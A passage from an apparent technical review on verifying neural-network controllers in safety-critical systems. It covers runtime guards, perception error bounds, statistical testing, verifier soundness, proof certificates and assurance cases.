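In the example, a robot climbs a hill, and on each move it advances one step or slips back one. In the model, the chance of slipping is 1/4, so the distance to the target should shrink by half a step per move on average. The test scores each slip 3/4 and each advance −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. An imaginary fortune M starts at 1, and each score W multiplies it by 1 + λW, where the stake λ depends only on earlier observations. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies M by 1.375 and an advance multiplies it by 0.875.

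If the certificate holds, M cannot grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An alarm set to go off at M = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long the robot runs. If the robot actually slips half the time, M typically reaches 20 after about 32 moves.

Real violations can take far longer to detect. In a simulated building with a 12% heating loss, the certificate failed only in some states. The version of the test that gives more weight to observations from nearby states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations. The versions that weighted all observations equally or favoured recent ones never raised an alarm. When Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a linear controller's commands by 5%, the certificate was violated at every step, but no version raised an alarm in more than 19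 of 50 runs. When they weakened the commands by 20%, every version detected the violation in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the version.

At ten observations a second, 1,349 observations take more than two minutes. An alarm that takes this long comes too late to trigger emergency braking, but it could be a reason to reduce speed or take a vehicle out of service. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. Giacobbe and colleagues leave the question of how to respond to an alarm for future work.

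### How guards fail

If a switch happens too late, the recordings show the system already outside the recoverable set when the fallback takes over. Designers can fix this by including all delays in T and keeping a physical margin. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot's safety value occasionally fell slightly below zero, but the robot avoided collisions because its guard treated obstacles as larger than they were.

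An unsafe fallback is harder to notice. If the fallback stops the car on a motorway, replacing the learned controller's command creates a hazard that shows up only when the cars behind brake suddenly. The definition of "recoverable" must therefore include the traffic behind, and the fallback must end somewhere the car can safely remain, such as the hard shoulder. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as the fallback in their flight tests.

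Those flights, in a modified F-16 in September 2024, also show what happens when control passes back and forth too often. The guard blends the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_fallback, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

Here h measures the distance from the edge of the recoverable set, and β sets how quickly the pilot regains control. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits, but it oscillated gently while the pilot pushed against one of them. Giving the fallback more weight would have reduced the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control. With plain switching, the usual remedy for oscillation is a minimum time in the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses such a "dwell time" to let the system stabilise before the main controller returns, though the system then spends more time under the slower controller.

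Wrong sensor input may not show up in the guard's own records. If the true gap is 35 m and the sensor reports 45 m, the guard's check allows coasting. If engineers know the largest possible sensor error, they can add it to the required gap. An assumption monitor may catch a reading that jumps impossibly far, but detecting a steady error requires an independent sensor. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the guard shares a sensor, power supply or processor with the network, one fault can disable both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore requires the safety case to analyse these shared parts.

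A guard can also push a learned controller into states its training never covered. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found this with a barrier-function filter on a real robot. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a 37% higher success rate. Slowing down does not help if something blocks the path, so *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the controller on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths.

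A controller that trains behind a guard may never learn to avoid danger. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents that had learned a version of the game Snake with a shield did worse without it than agents that had never had one, even when they had lost 100 points for every blocked action during training. The problem stays hidden as long as the guard prevents every accident, so engineers have to look for it in the intervention rate or switch the guard off in simulation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes gradually reducing how often the shield is applied towards the end of training, so that the agent experiences the consequences of its mistakes. The guard would stay on when the system is on the road, but a controller that depends on it has no other protection if one of the guard's assumptions fails.

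## Controllers that rely on cameras or are too large to verify

The proofs and guards described so far mostly assume that the controller is given the gap to the car ahead. If the gap comes from a camera, a neural network has to estimate it from an image, and a proof about the car must cover every image the camera might produce, a set nobody can write down. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that a range of aircraft positions on a runway is easy to specify, but specifying the range of camera images would mean defining every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. Allowing a small change in each pixel of a recorded image covers sensor noise but not skid marks or a change of lighting.

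Size is a separate obstacle. Closed-loop tools verify controllers with about a thousand neurons, while policies that drive cars or robots from images can have millions or billions of parameters. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the growing complexity that made learned policies useful also makes them hard to trust.

Engineers can bound the camera's errors, replace the camera with a model of it, rely on statistics from test runs, or verify only a small component that can override any command.

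### Bounding the perception error

If the estimated state is always within a known distance of the true one, the verifier can ignore the images and check the controller against every estimate within that distance. In the two-neuron example, the controller outputs −x and the plant is x⁺ = x + 0.5u. If the controller sees x + e instead of x, the next state is

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5e

With errors of up to 0.4 in either direction, a state in [−1, 1] moves into [−0.7, 0.7], so [−1, 1] is still an invariant. It remains an invariant for errors of up to 1.

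Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do the same for nonlinear systems. Let l(x) be the margin to failure, which for an aircraft on a runway is its distance from the nearer edge. Their method computes a function V(x, t), the smallest margin that the worst possible errors can cause between time t and the end of the run. At the end, V equals l. The method then works backwards in small steps:

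V(x, t) = min( l(x), min over e of V(x⁺, t + Δt) )

where x⁺ is the state that follows from x after a time Δt if the perception error is e. A state is safe if V is positive there. As Δt shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, which gives the method its name.

The main test was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway whose edges lie 10 m from the centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset p and heading error θ from the images of a wing camera, and the steering law turns the aircraft at the rate

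tan(−0.013 p − 0.44 θ)

The aircraft settles where the two terms cancel, so a constant heading error of one degree moves it about 0.6 m to the side. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and computed V for a series of bounds, each containing a larger share of those errors than the last. Each computation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. Starting from the centreline, the aircraft was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the errors. With a bound that contained 99.7%, the original steering law failed, but others with different gains still passed.

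A run contains many images, so the chance that at least one has an error outside the bound is much higher than the 0.32% rate for a single image. If errors were independent, the chance would be 6% for a 20-second run at one image per second and 72% at 20 images per second. A single such error would probably not push the aircraft off the runway, because the worst case requires errors that persist, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

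In a second study, Lin and colleagues analysed a rover that navigates by camera at night. With its headlights off, its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction. For one of the rover's controllers, 10,000 simulated runs from each state missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found, because the simulations used random errors, which rarely push in the same harmful direction for long. The method also gave tighter results than the set-based tool NNV, which flagged a set of possibly unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large on a simplified version of the problem.

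However, the method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, three state variables need a million points and six need a trillion. A strict proof would also need a bound on the numerical error from the grid.

### Choosing the bound by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can bound the error over a whole run. Suppose engineers record 999 approaches to an obstacle, note the largest distance error in each, and take the 990th smallest of these as the bound. If the next approach comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when added to the list. Only ten of those ranks are above the bound, so the chance of exceeding it is at most 1%. If a verifier has shown that the car is safe for every error within the bound, the next approach is safe with a probability of at least 99%, assuming the model matches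 the real car.

This argument holds however the network works and however its errors are distributed, as long as the recorded runs and the new one are interchangeable. They are not if the weather, the camera or the controller changes. The controller matters because it affects where the car goes, and so which images the camera captures.

The 99% is also an average over all approaches. If one approach in eleven happens at dusk, the bound could hold in 99.9% of daytime approaches and only 90% of those at dusk. And n recorded runs cannot certify a risk below 1/(n + 1), so certifying a risk of one in a million would take about a million runs.

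The bound can also vary with the state, for instance to allow larger errors when the obstacle is far away. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites state-dependent bounds as something a perception component's written specification could include.

### Replacing the camera with an image model

An error bound treats every error within it as possible in every state, even if no image would cause it. An image model avoids this by generating the images that belong to each state. If engineers connect such a model to the controller, the combined network takes the state as its input, and a verifier can analyse the whole loop. Some early work used exact geometric formulas for the image, but Katz and colleagues note that complicated real scenes often have no such formula.

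The taxiing aircraft was the main test case for learned image models. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) searched for the most likely sequences of image disturbances that make the aircraft fail. To get a proof rather than search for failures, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which an image generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's offset, its heading and two "latent" numbers, which represent everything else that changes the picture, such as which part of a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

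Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells, computed the lowest and highest steering command for each cell, and used these to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. Most starting states on the runway proved safe. The exceptions were mainly states where the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outwards. For starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and then stopped changing. That region is an invariant, meaning the aircraft stays inside it once there, so the result for these starts holds indefinitely.

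The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and the generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. After a first round of verification, Katz and colleagues found that extreme latent values often gave distorted images, so they cut the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8. This may well have made the model more realistic, but it also meant that the proof covered fewer images. To compare generators, they then measured how far each training image was from the closest image each generator could produce.

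*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications that made this study possible. The controller used 8 × 16 pixel greyscale versions of the original 200 × 360 colour images, and a smaller network replaced the first generator, which the verifier could not easily handle.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses a further weakness of GANs. A latent number in a GAN has no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting or weather a proof for "all values between −0.8 and 0.8" covers. In the paper's image model, each latent is a physical quantity with a stated range. For colour driving scenes, the model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million in an earlier GAN. It also reproduces unseen images better, scoring 0.82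 against the GAN's 0.49 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

They applied their verification procedure to a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from 32 × 32 images, and a second sets the brakes 20 times a second. The starting states cover distances from 0 to 60 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells. The procedure first simulates each cell to look for crashes. If it finds none, it computes reachable sets forwards, splits them where necessary, and finally works backwards from the crash states.

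| Image model and method | Verified cells | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, 2024 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour model, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row are ones the procedure had not yet reached. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

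Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32% of the starting states the obstacle is closer than that, and no controller could prevent a crash. Most of the falsified cells are therefore not caused by the network. The model also slows the car at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off, which is enough to stop in time from another 39% of the states. The camera can affect the outcome only in the remaining 30% or so. The 2024 method verified fewer cells than would be safe if the car never braked. The 2026 method verified far more, so its results do show that the network brakes when necessary.

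The colour result uses a convolutional perception network, an older design that verifiers handle fairly well. Networks with attention layers, which many newer vision models use, are harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network with 1.73 million parameters. The last network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the other two. An engineer may therefore have to choose between the most accurate network and one that can be verified.

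All the images came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their model to the camera it replaces. Even a good image model generates images that differ somewhat from the real ones, and the perception network might react to the difference. A complete proof would also have to bound this reaction, which brings back the problem of bounding perception errors, though the errors should be smaller.

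### What clean test runs can show

Test runs need neither an error bound nor an image model, and they work for a network of any size. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 10,000 runs produce no failure, the bound is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 runs.

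Road deaths are much rarer than that. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a fleet would need

3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years. If one death occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n and the distance to 431 million miles. The target also moves as human driving gets safer. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the death-free distance to 294 million miles.

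Showing that a car's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers would take even more driving, 11 billion miles according to RAND figures quoted in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) works through examples with one death and with 43, using both classical methods and Bayesian ones, which combine the test record with prior beliefs. It finds the required distance prohibitive in every case.

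A large fleet can now drive these distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its cars with human drivers on more frequent events, because a difference in their rates can be detected after fewer miles. The cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% below the 58 expected at the human rate for the same areas. This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers on those roads over that period.

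The evidence does not automatically extend to other roads. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.39 such crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, and none of the cities it compares gets much snow. A small change in conditions can dominate the failure rate. Suppose 10,000 clean runs all took place by day, and the system then makes one run in ten at night. If it fails in 1% of night runs, the overall failure rate could be

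0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0013

which is more than four times the bound from the tests. The daytime runs provide no information about that 1%.

A software update causes the same difficulty. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) asks what happens to billions of test miles if a single line of the planning code changes, and *Certified Control* (2021) states that any code change invalidates the statistical evidence. This rule is strict, since a minor update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the 3/n calculation does not distinguish minor updates from dangerous ones. Retraining can change every output, but after a cell-by-cell repair, runs that never entered a repaired cell still count as evidence. Waymo judges the readiness of each software release through its safety framework and later checks that framework against the crash record.

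### Verifying only a small component

A large policy can also pass its output through a small network that chooses the final action. In the robots built by Corsi and colleagues, the large part takes the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small part, which has two layers of 32 neurons, combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors, such as distances from a laser scanner, to choose an action.

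The verifier analyses only the small network. A typical requirement is that the robot must not drive forward if the scanner reports an obstacle just ahead. This requirement must hold for every value the large part could send, so it holds even if the large part misreads the image or the instruction. The verifier divides the small network's inputs into a certified region, where the requirements hold, and the rest, where a runtime guard checks each action.

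One of the robots used SmolVLA, an existing vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a large network that maps camera images and written instructions to robot movements. The simulation results were:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Success, without → with guard | Violations, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
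| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

The guard lowered the SmolVLA robot's success rate by 12 percentage points, although it changed only 1.13% of the robot's actions. The 3/n rule also applies to the zeros in the last column. If each figure comes from 100 episodes for each of three training runs, no violations in 300 episodes gives an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate.

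"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than in most of the earlier proofs. The tool samples the inputs and concludes, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. A robot does not visit all inputs equally often. Corsi and colleagues prove a bound on the violation rate that multiplies the 0.5% by the size of the certified region and by how strongly the robot concentrates on its most visited inputs. If it visits some inputs 100 times as often as uniform sampling would, the bound for the custom indoor robot is

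0.005 × 0.789 × 100 ≈ 39%

which is too loose to be useful, though the real rate may be far lower.

The requirements also each cover a single decision, so they do not rule out collisions by themselves. The same is true of the ACAS Xu property about intruders straight ahead. In principle, a verifier could instead check the small final network against a proved control envelope, as VerSAILLE does.

The small network also cannot enforce a rule that can't be stated in terms of its sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. A laser scanner does not recognise a glass, so following this rule depends on the large model, which nobody has verified.

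### Policies built on foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. VLAs are one use of such models in robotics. Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda for assuring systems that contain foundation models and advise against trying to prove the whole model correct.

In the design they propose, the foundation model helps turn sensor data into a symbolic world model instead of controlling the vehicle directly. The world model explicitly describes the objects present, their positions and their relations. Each component has a contract that states the conditions it assumes, such as sensor quality or lighting, and the properties its output should have, such as a limited position error. If those conditions are not met, the component must report "unknown" rather than pass on a guess. Verifiers check the contracts and the software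 that works with the world model, and a Simplex arrangement takes over if something goes wrong during operation.

Several parts of this design exist separately, including contracts, network verifiers and runtime guards, but their combination is a proposal. Zheng and colleagues describe verified planners that use foundation models as an open research direction, and say alarm thresholds tuned by testing are not formal guarantees.

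The contracts also leave open the hard problem of pedestrians that the perception component misses. A limit on position error is useful for a pedestrian the model has detected, but a missed pedestrian does not appear in the world model, so there is no estimated position to compare with the true one. Showing that the model rarely misses anyone again requires test data, which has the same limits as clean runs.

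The design would also exclude policies that turn images straight into movements, such as VLAs and end-to-end driving networks. For VLAs, the small final network of Corsi and colleagues has at least worked in simulation with an existing model. For end-to-end driving, the emergency-braking study gives an idea of how much progress is still needed. Its car has two state variables and a single stationary obstacle, and its perception network estimates only one distance. With the 1.73-million-parameter attention network, the verifier still needed about an hour of GPU time for each cell it verified.

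## Checking the verifier and its proofs

The programs that produce these proofs can have bugs too. A "verified" verdict for the following car is only believable if several things are true besides the mathematics:

- the tool's code implements its method correctly
- the tool's arithmetic accounts for rounding
- the tool reads the model and the requirement the way the engineers meant them
- the network in the car computes the same thing as the network in the proof

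Together, the things that users have to take on trust are called the trusted base.

The third item matters because for years network verifiers shared a file format for requirements that had no precisely defined syntax. Ladner and colleagues report that each team wrote its own parser and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version of the format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and common parsers. For the fourth item, engineers can compare checksums to confirm that the car holds the right weights, but this doesn't show that the car's processor adds numbers the way the verifier models it.

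### Rounding and the order of addition

Suppose the last neuron of a network adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the car brakes if the sum is greater than 0.6. In exact arithmetic the sum is 0.6, so the car does not brake. A computer that uses the common 64-bit floating-point format gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, but 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first. Two machines that add the numbers in different orders can therefore make different braking decisions with the same network and inputs.

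Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, so the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs the processor handles at once. Rounding differences between orders are larger when big numbers cancel. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit.

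Careful verifiers round their bounds outwards so that the bounds contain the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that the result on the actual machine may still lie outside those bounds. They tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on networks designed to behave differently when the precision or the order of addition changes. Every configuration failed at least two of the four tests.

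An ordinary network is unlikely to be this sensitive, and a safety margin helps. If a neuron adds 100 numbers between −1 and 1 in the 32-bit format, rounding changes the sum by at most about 0.0006, whatever the order. A margin larger than this covers the rounding error in that sum, but a whole network needs such a bound for every layer. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision in the deployed system and having the verifier follow them exactly.

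Another option is to analyse the network's program code, including its floating-point rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 verification problems of this kind with known answers. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, most results were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. The most successful tool solved 371 problems.

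### Wrong verdicts

A wrong "verified" is hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most benchmark problems. In the yearly competition for network verifiers, a "verified" answer is scored as incorrect only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise it earns full points, so a tool with no answers scored as incorrect may still be unsound. In 2026, 8 of the 13 tools had at least one answer scored as incorrect, a count that includes reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from prompts.

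Some researchers test verifiers by building problems whose answers they know in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems that all have counterexamples, some hidden from the usual search methods. If one of these problems is reported as "verified", the verifier probably has a bug.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, did the opposite and built networks that cannot violate their requirement. One of their designs starts with the function

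t + max(α − x, 0) + max(x − β, 0)

which equals t for every x between α and β. For those inputs, the rest of the network receives a constant, so its output cannot change, however large and complicated it is. They ran five verifiers on 225 problems of various designs, and several reported violations that cannot exist, mostly because of numerical tolerances.

A separate test on networks that violate their requirement exposed a bug in a popular verifier, which mishandled conditions containing "or" and declared unsafe networks verified. The developers have since fixed the bug. This kind of error is much worse than a false alarm, which only wastes an engineer's time, because it could put an unsafe controller on the road.

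### Proof certificates

A counterexample makes a "falsified" verdict easy to check, and a proof certificate does the same for "verified". The verifier records enough detail in the certificate for a second, much simpler program to confirm the result, so only the second program has to be trusted. Solvers for propositional logic already produce such certificates, and Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for network verifiers.

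It works because checking is usually easier than finding. In the Taylor-model calculation for the lead car, the tool had to guess a remainder of ±0.004, but a single integration confirmed the guess. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, turn this into a certificate. For each time step, the reachability tool exports its polynomial, its remainder and the set it started from. The checker then confirms that

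1. integrating once more gives a result strictly inside the remainder
2. each step ends inside the starting set of the next
3. the enclosures satisfy the safety condition

Qian and Platzer show that every enclosure that meets the first two conditions has a proof in differential dynamic logic. They wrote the checker in Lean, a general-purpose proof assistant, and used Lean to prove that the checker accepts only true claims.

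They took ten problems from past ARCH competitions, all with nonlinear plants and no neural networks, and extracted 17 certificates covering eight of them.

| Tool | Certificates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 8 | 8 |
| Flow* | 4 | 0 |
| JuliaReach | 5 | 0 |

A certificate can be rejected even when the enclosure is correct, but the rejections led Qian and Platzer to other problems where the enclosure is wrong. For the equation ẋ = x², Flow* reported "safe" for a limit that a true solution exceeds by about 0.00000005. The solver behind JuliaReach also produced an enclosure that misses the true solution by about 0.000002. These gaps are small, so verdicts with a comfortable margin are probably still right. The errors are relevant to learned controllers, though, because Verisig relied on Flow* and JuliaReach is one of the main tools in the competition for neural controllers.

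Checking the accepted certificates took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes, and the largest certificate was 767 megabytes. Qian and Platzer don't report how long the original computations took, so the relative overhead of checking is unknown. A second version of the checker, inside KeYmaera X, took 459 seconds to check the first ten steps of one certificate. At that rate, all 10,001 steps would take more than five days, whereas the Lean version took 103 seconds. The Lean version is faster partly because it runs compiled code, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

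These certificates cover only a limited time. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, aim to cover unlimited time by certifying a control envelope. A numerical tool computes the envelope as a zonotope whose points are pairs of a state and a command. The proof must show that, from any pair in the set, the system stays safe for one control period and ends in a state for which the set contains a command. Safety in every later period then follows by induction. KeYmaera X encloses the motion during one period with a Taylor model, after which it remains to check whether one zonotope lies inside another.

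General arithmetic solvers are too slow to prove that one set lies inside another, so an ordinary numerical program searches for a witness. Suppose the inner set consists of the points 0.1 + 0.75λ and the outer set of the points μ, where λ and μ each range from −1 to 1. Setting μ = 0.1 + 0.75λ expresses every inner point as an outer one, which is allowed because 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.85 is at most 1. The numbers 0.1 and 0.75 are the witness. In higher dimensions the witness is a matrix and a vector, which KeYmaera X can check with just multiplication and addition. Rounding would keep the equations from holding exactly, so Hellwig and colleagues allow a small error ε and tighten the bound to compensate, here to 0.85 ≤ 1 − ε.

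The paper tests its pipeline on a mass pushed along a line and on a jet engine model with two state variables. In both cases it checks the final containment by looking at a plot, although its theorem could supply a formal proof. The case studies therefore demonstrate most of the steps but not a complete machine-checked proof. The paper gives no computing times.

### Language models as provers

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones, to do the expert's job of finding invariants and choosing proof rules. The model analyses the problem and writes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again.

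One of the five case studies concerns prey x and predators y that change according to

x′ = ax − bxy, y′ = dxy − gy

A forest manager can add animals at unpredictable intervals and must keep two populations, x and y, above a minimum for as long as the process runs. The manager can do this by adding animals until x = g/d and y = a/b. Both rates of change are then zero, so the populations stay the same however long the next interval lasts. GPT-5 found this argument and wrote a 49-line script that proves it for all values of the constants that meet the stated assumptions.

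The system proved all five case studies, while KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none. A version that kept the full history of attempts instead of summaries proved two. A case counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded within a total budget of $24. A human expert had taken three days to prove the case of a reactor's coolant system. The system's first four attempts at it, run in parallel, produced a proof in under an hour for about $7. The system also synthesised and proved control envelopes for four of the five cases, with four attempts and $10 for each case.

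Such a prover can be useful even if it is unreliable, because the checker rejects bad scripts. If one attempt in four succeeds, eight independent attempts have about a 90% chance of producing at least one correct proof. The checker is needed to distinguish a correct proof from plausible failures.

This makes the checker's soundness more important. The script for the forest works around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocks a valid step, which is only a nuisance. A bug that let it accept an invalid step would be dangerous, and a program that tries hundreds of scripts is more likely to trigger such a bug than a person who writes one. KeYmaera X limits this risk by passing every step through a small core.

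### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Checking a proof cannot show whether the formula describes the real system or what people want from it. For the cruise control benchmark, even a valid certificate would not show that the car responds to the traffic ahead.

Hellwig and colleagues' example of a moving mass has the same kind of problem. Its description includes a disturbance that can shift the position by up to 0.1 m per second. The error band of its Taylor model grows by only about a millionth of a metre per second, so a proof based on that model would cover an undisturbed mass rather than the one described. Kabra and colleagues also tested their synthesis system without its planning step. The system produced verified solutions for three cases, but one was not what the instructions had asked for.

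People therefore still have to read the statement, and they can only do that if it is short. Nobody can review a 767-megabyte certificate, so Qian and Platzer's checker also takes a one- or two-line safety condition from the user and proves that the certificate implies it.

### Checking the compiled monitor

The runtime monitors that guard a learned controller are programs too, and an error in translating one into machine code could disable it. NASA writes some of its monitors in Copilot, a specialised language whose compiler produces C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents Copilot Verifier, which checks the compiler's output on every run. This is easier than proving the compiler correct for every possible monitor.

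Their example monitor averages the last five temperature readings and switches the heating off above 21 degrees. All five readings start at 19.5. A new reading of 38.2 raises the average to 23.2, so the heating should go off. The C program stores the readings in a five-slot buffer and overwrites the oldest one each time. Copilot Verifier proves that

- the buffer and the specification agree at the start
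- if they agree before a reading, they agree after it
- both trigger the same actions with the same values

By induction, the two behave identically forever. The tool splits the proof of the second and third conditions into 44 small goals, 30 of which check that the program never reads or writes outside the buffer.

The tool found several bugs in Copilot, including memory errors. One bug made the function that returns the sign of a number give 1 for zero in the C code, instead of the 0 required by the specification. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center used the tool on drone monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. They added randomised tests of memory use, running time and crashes.

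Copilot Verifier checks that the specification and the C code apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, and it does not normally calculate rounding errors. The results match as long as the compiler does not rearrange the operations, so the tool analyses the code with optimisation switched off. If engineers switch it on for the final version, they have to trust the C compiler to preserve the code's behaviour. The trusted base also includes the tool's models of both languages. Scott and colleagues leave it to the engineers to show that the monitor enforces the property they intended.

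### Tool qualification

Safety standards include a procedure, called tool qualification, for deciding whether a project may rely on a tool. In civil aviation, a tool must be qualified if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The standard DO-330 sets five levels of rigour. The level depends on how critical the software is and on whether the tool could insert an error, as a code generator could, or only miss one, as a verifier could. Even at the lowest level, the project must state what it needs the tool to do, test that the tool does it in the environment where engineers will use it, and control the tool's version.

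Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, a manufacturer has to assess whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error or miss one, and how likely someone is to catch the malfunction. If the assessment gives too little confidence in the tool, the manufacturer has to provide evidence, for example from past use, from tests of the tool or from an assessment of how its developers work. Copilot, for example, has a disciplined development process. Its developers follow NASA's rules for research software. They trace every code change to a recorded issue, and they accept a bug fix only with a script that reproduces the bug and another that shows it is gone.

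Research verifiers fit badly into such procedures because they change constantly and each new version needs a fresh assessment. Certificates reduce this work by letting a smaller checker verify every output of a large tool. The argument for qualification then rests on the checker, which changes less often. This route is still incomplete for a car with a neural controller. Qian and Platzer's checker could cover the motion of a plant with polynomial equations, but the network's bounds would need their own certificates, and the competition does not yet require verifiers to produce them.

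## Building the assurance case from the evidence

A regulator who has a machine-checked proof about the following car can still ask whether the formula describes the danger, whether real brakes match the model, and whether the network on board is the one in the proof. An assurance case has to answer such questions in a form that outsiders can follow and challenge, which is hard to do in plain prose. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an air traffic control system whose safety case may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

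### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from 1998, presents the argument as a tree diagram. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) lists GSN's six elements. The examples in the table are for the following car.

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a claim to establish | The car does not hit the vehicle ahead on dry motorways |
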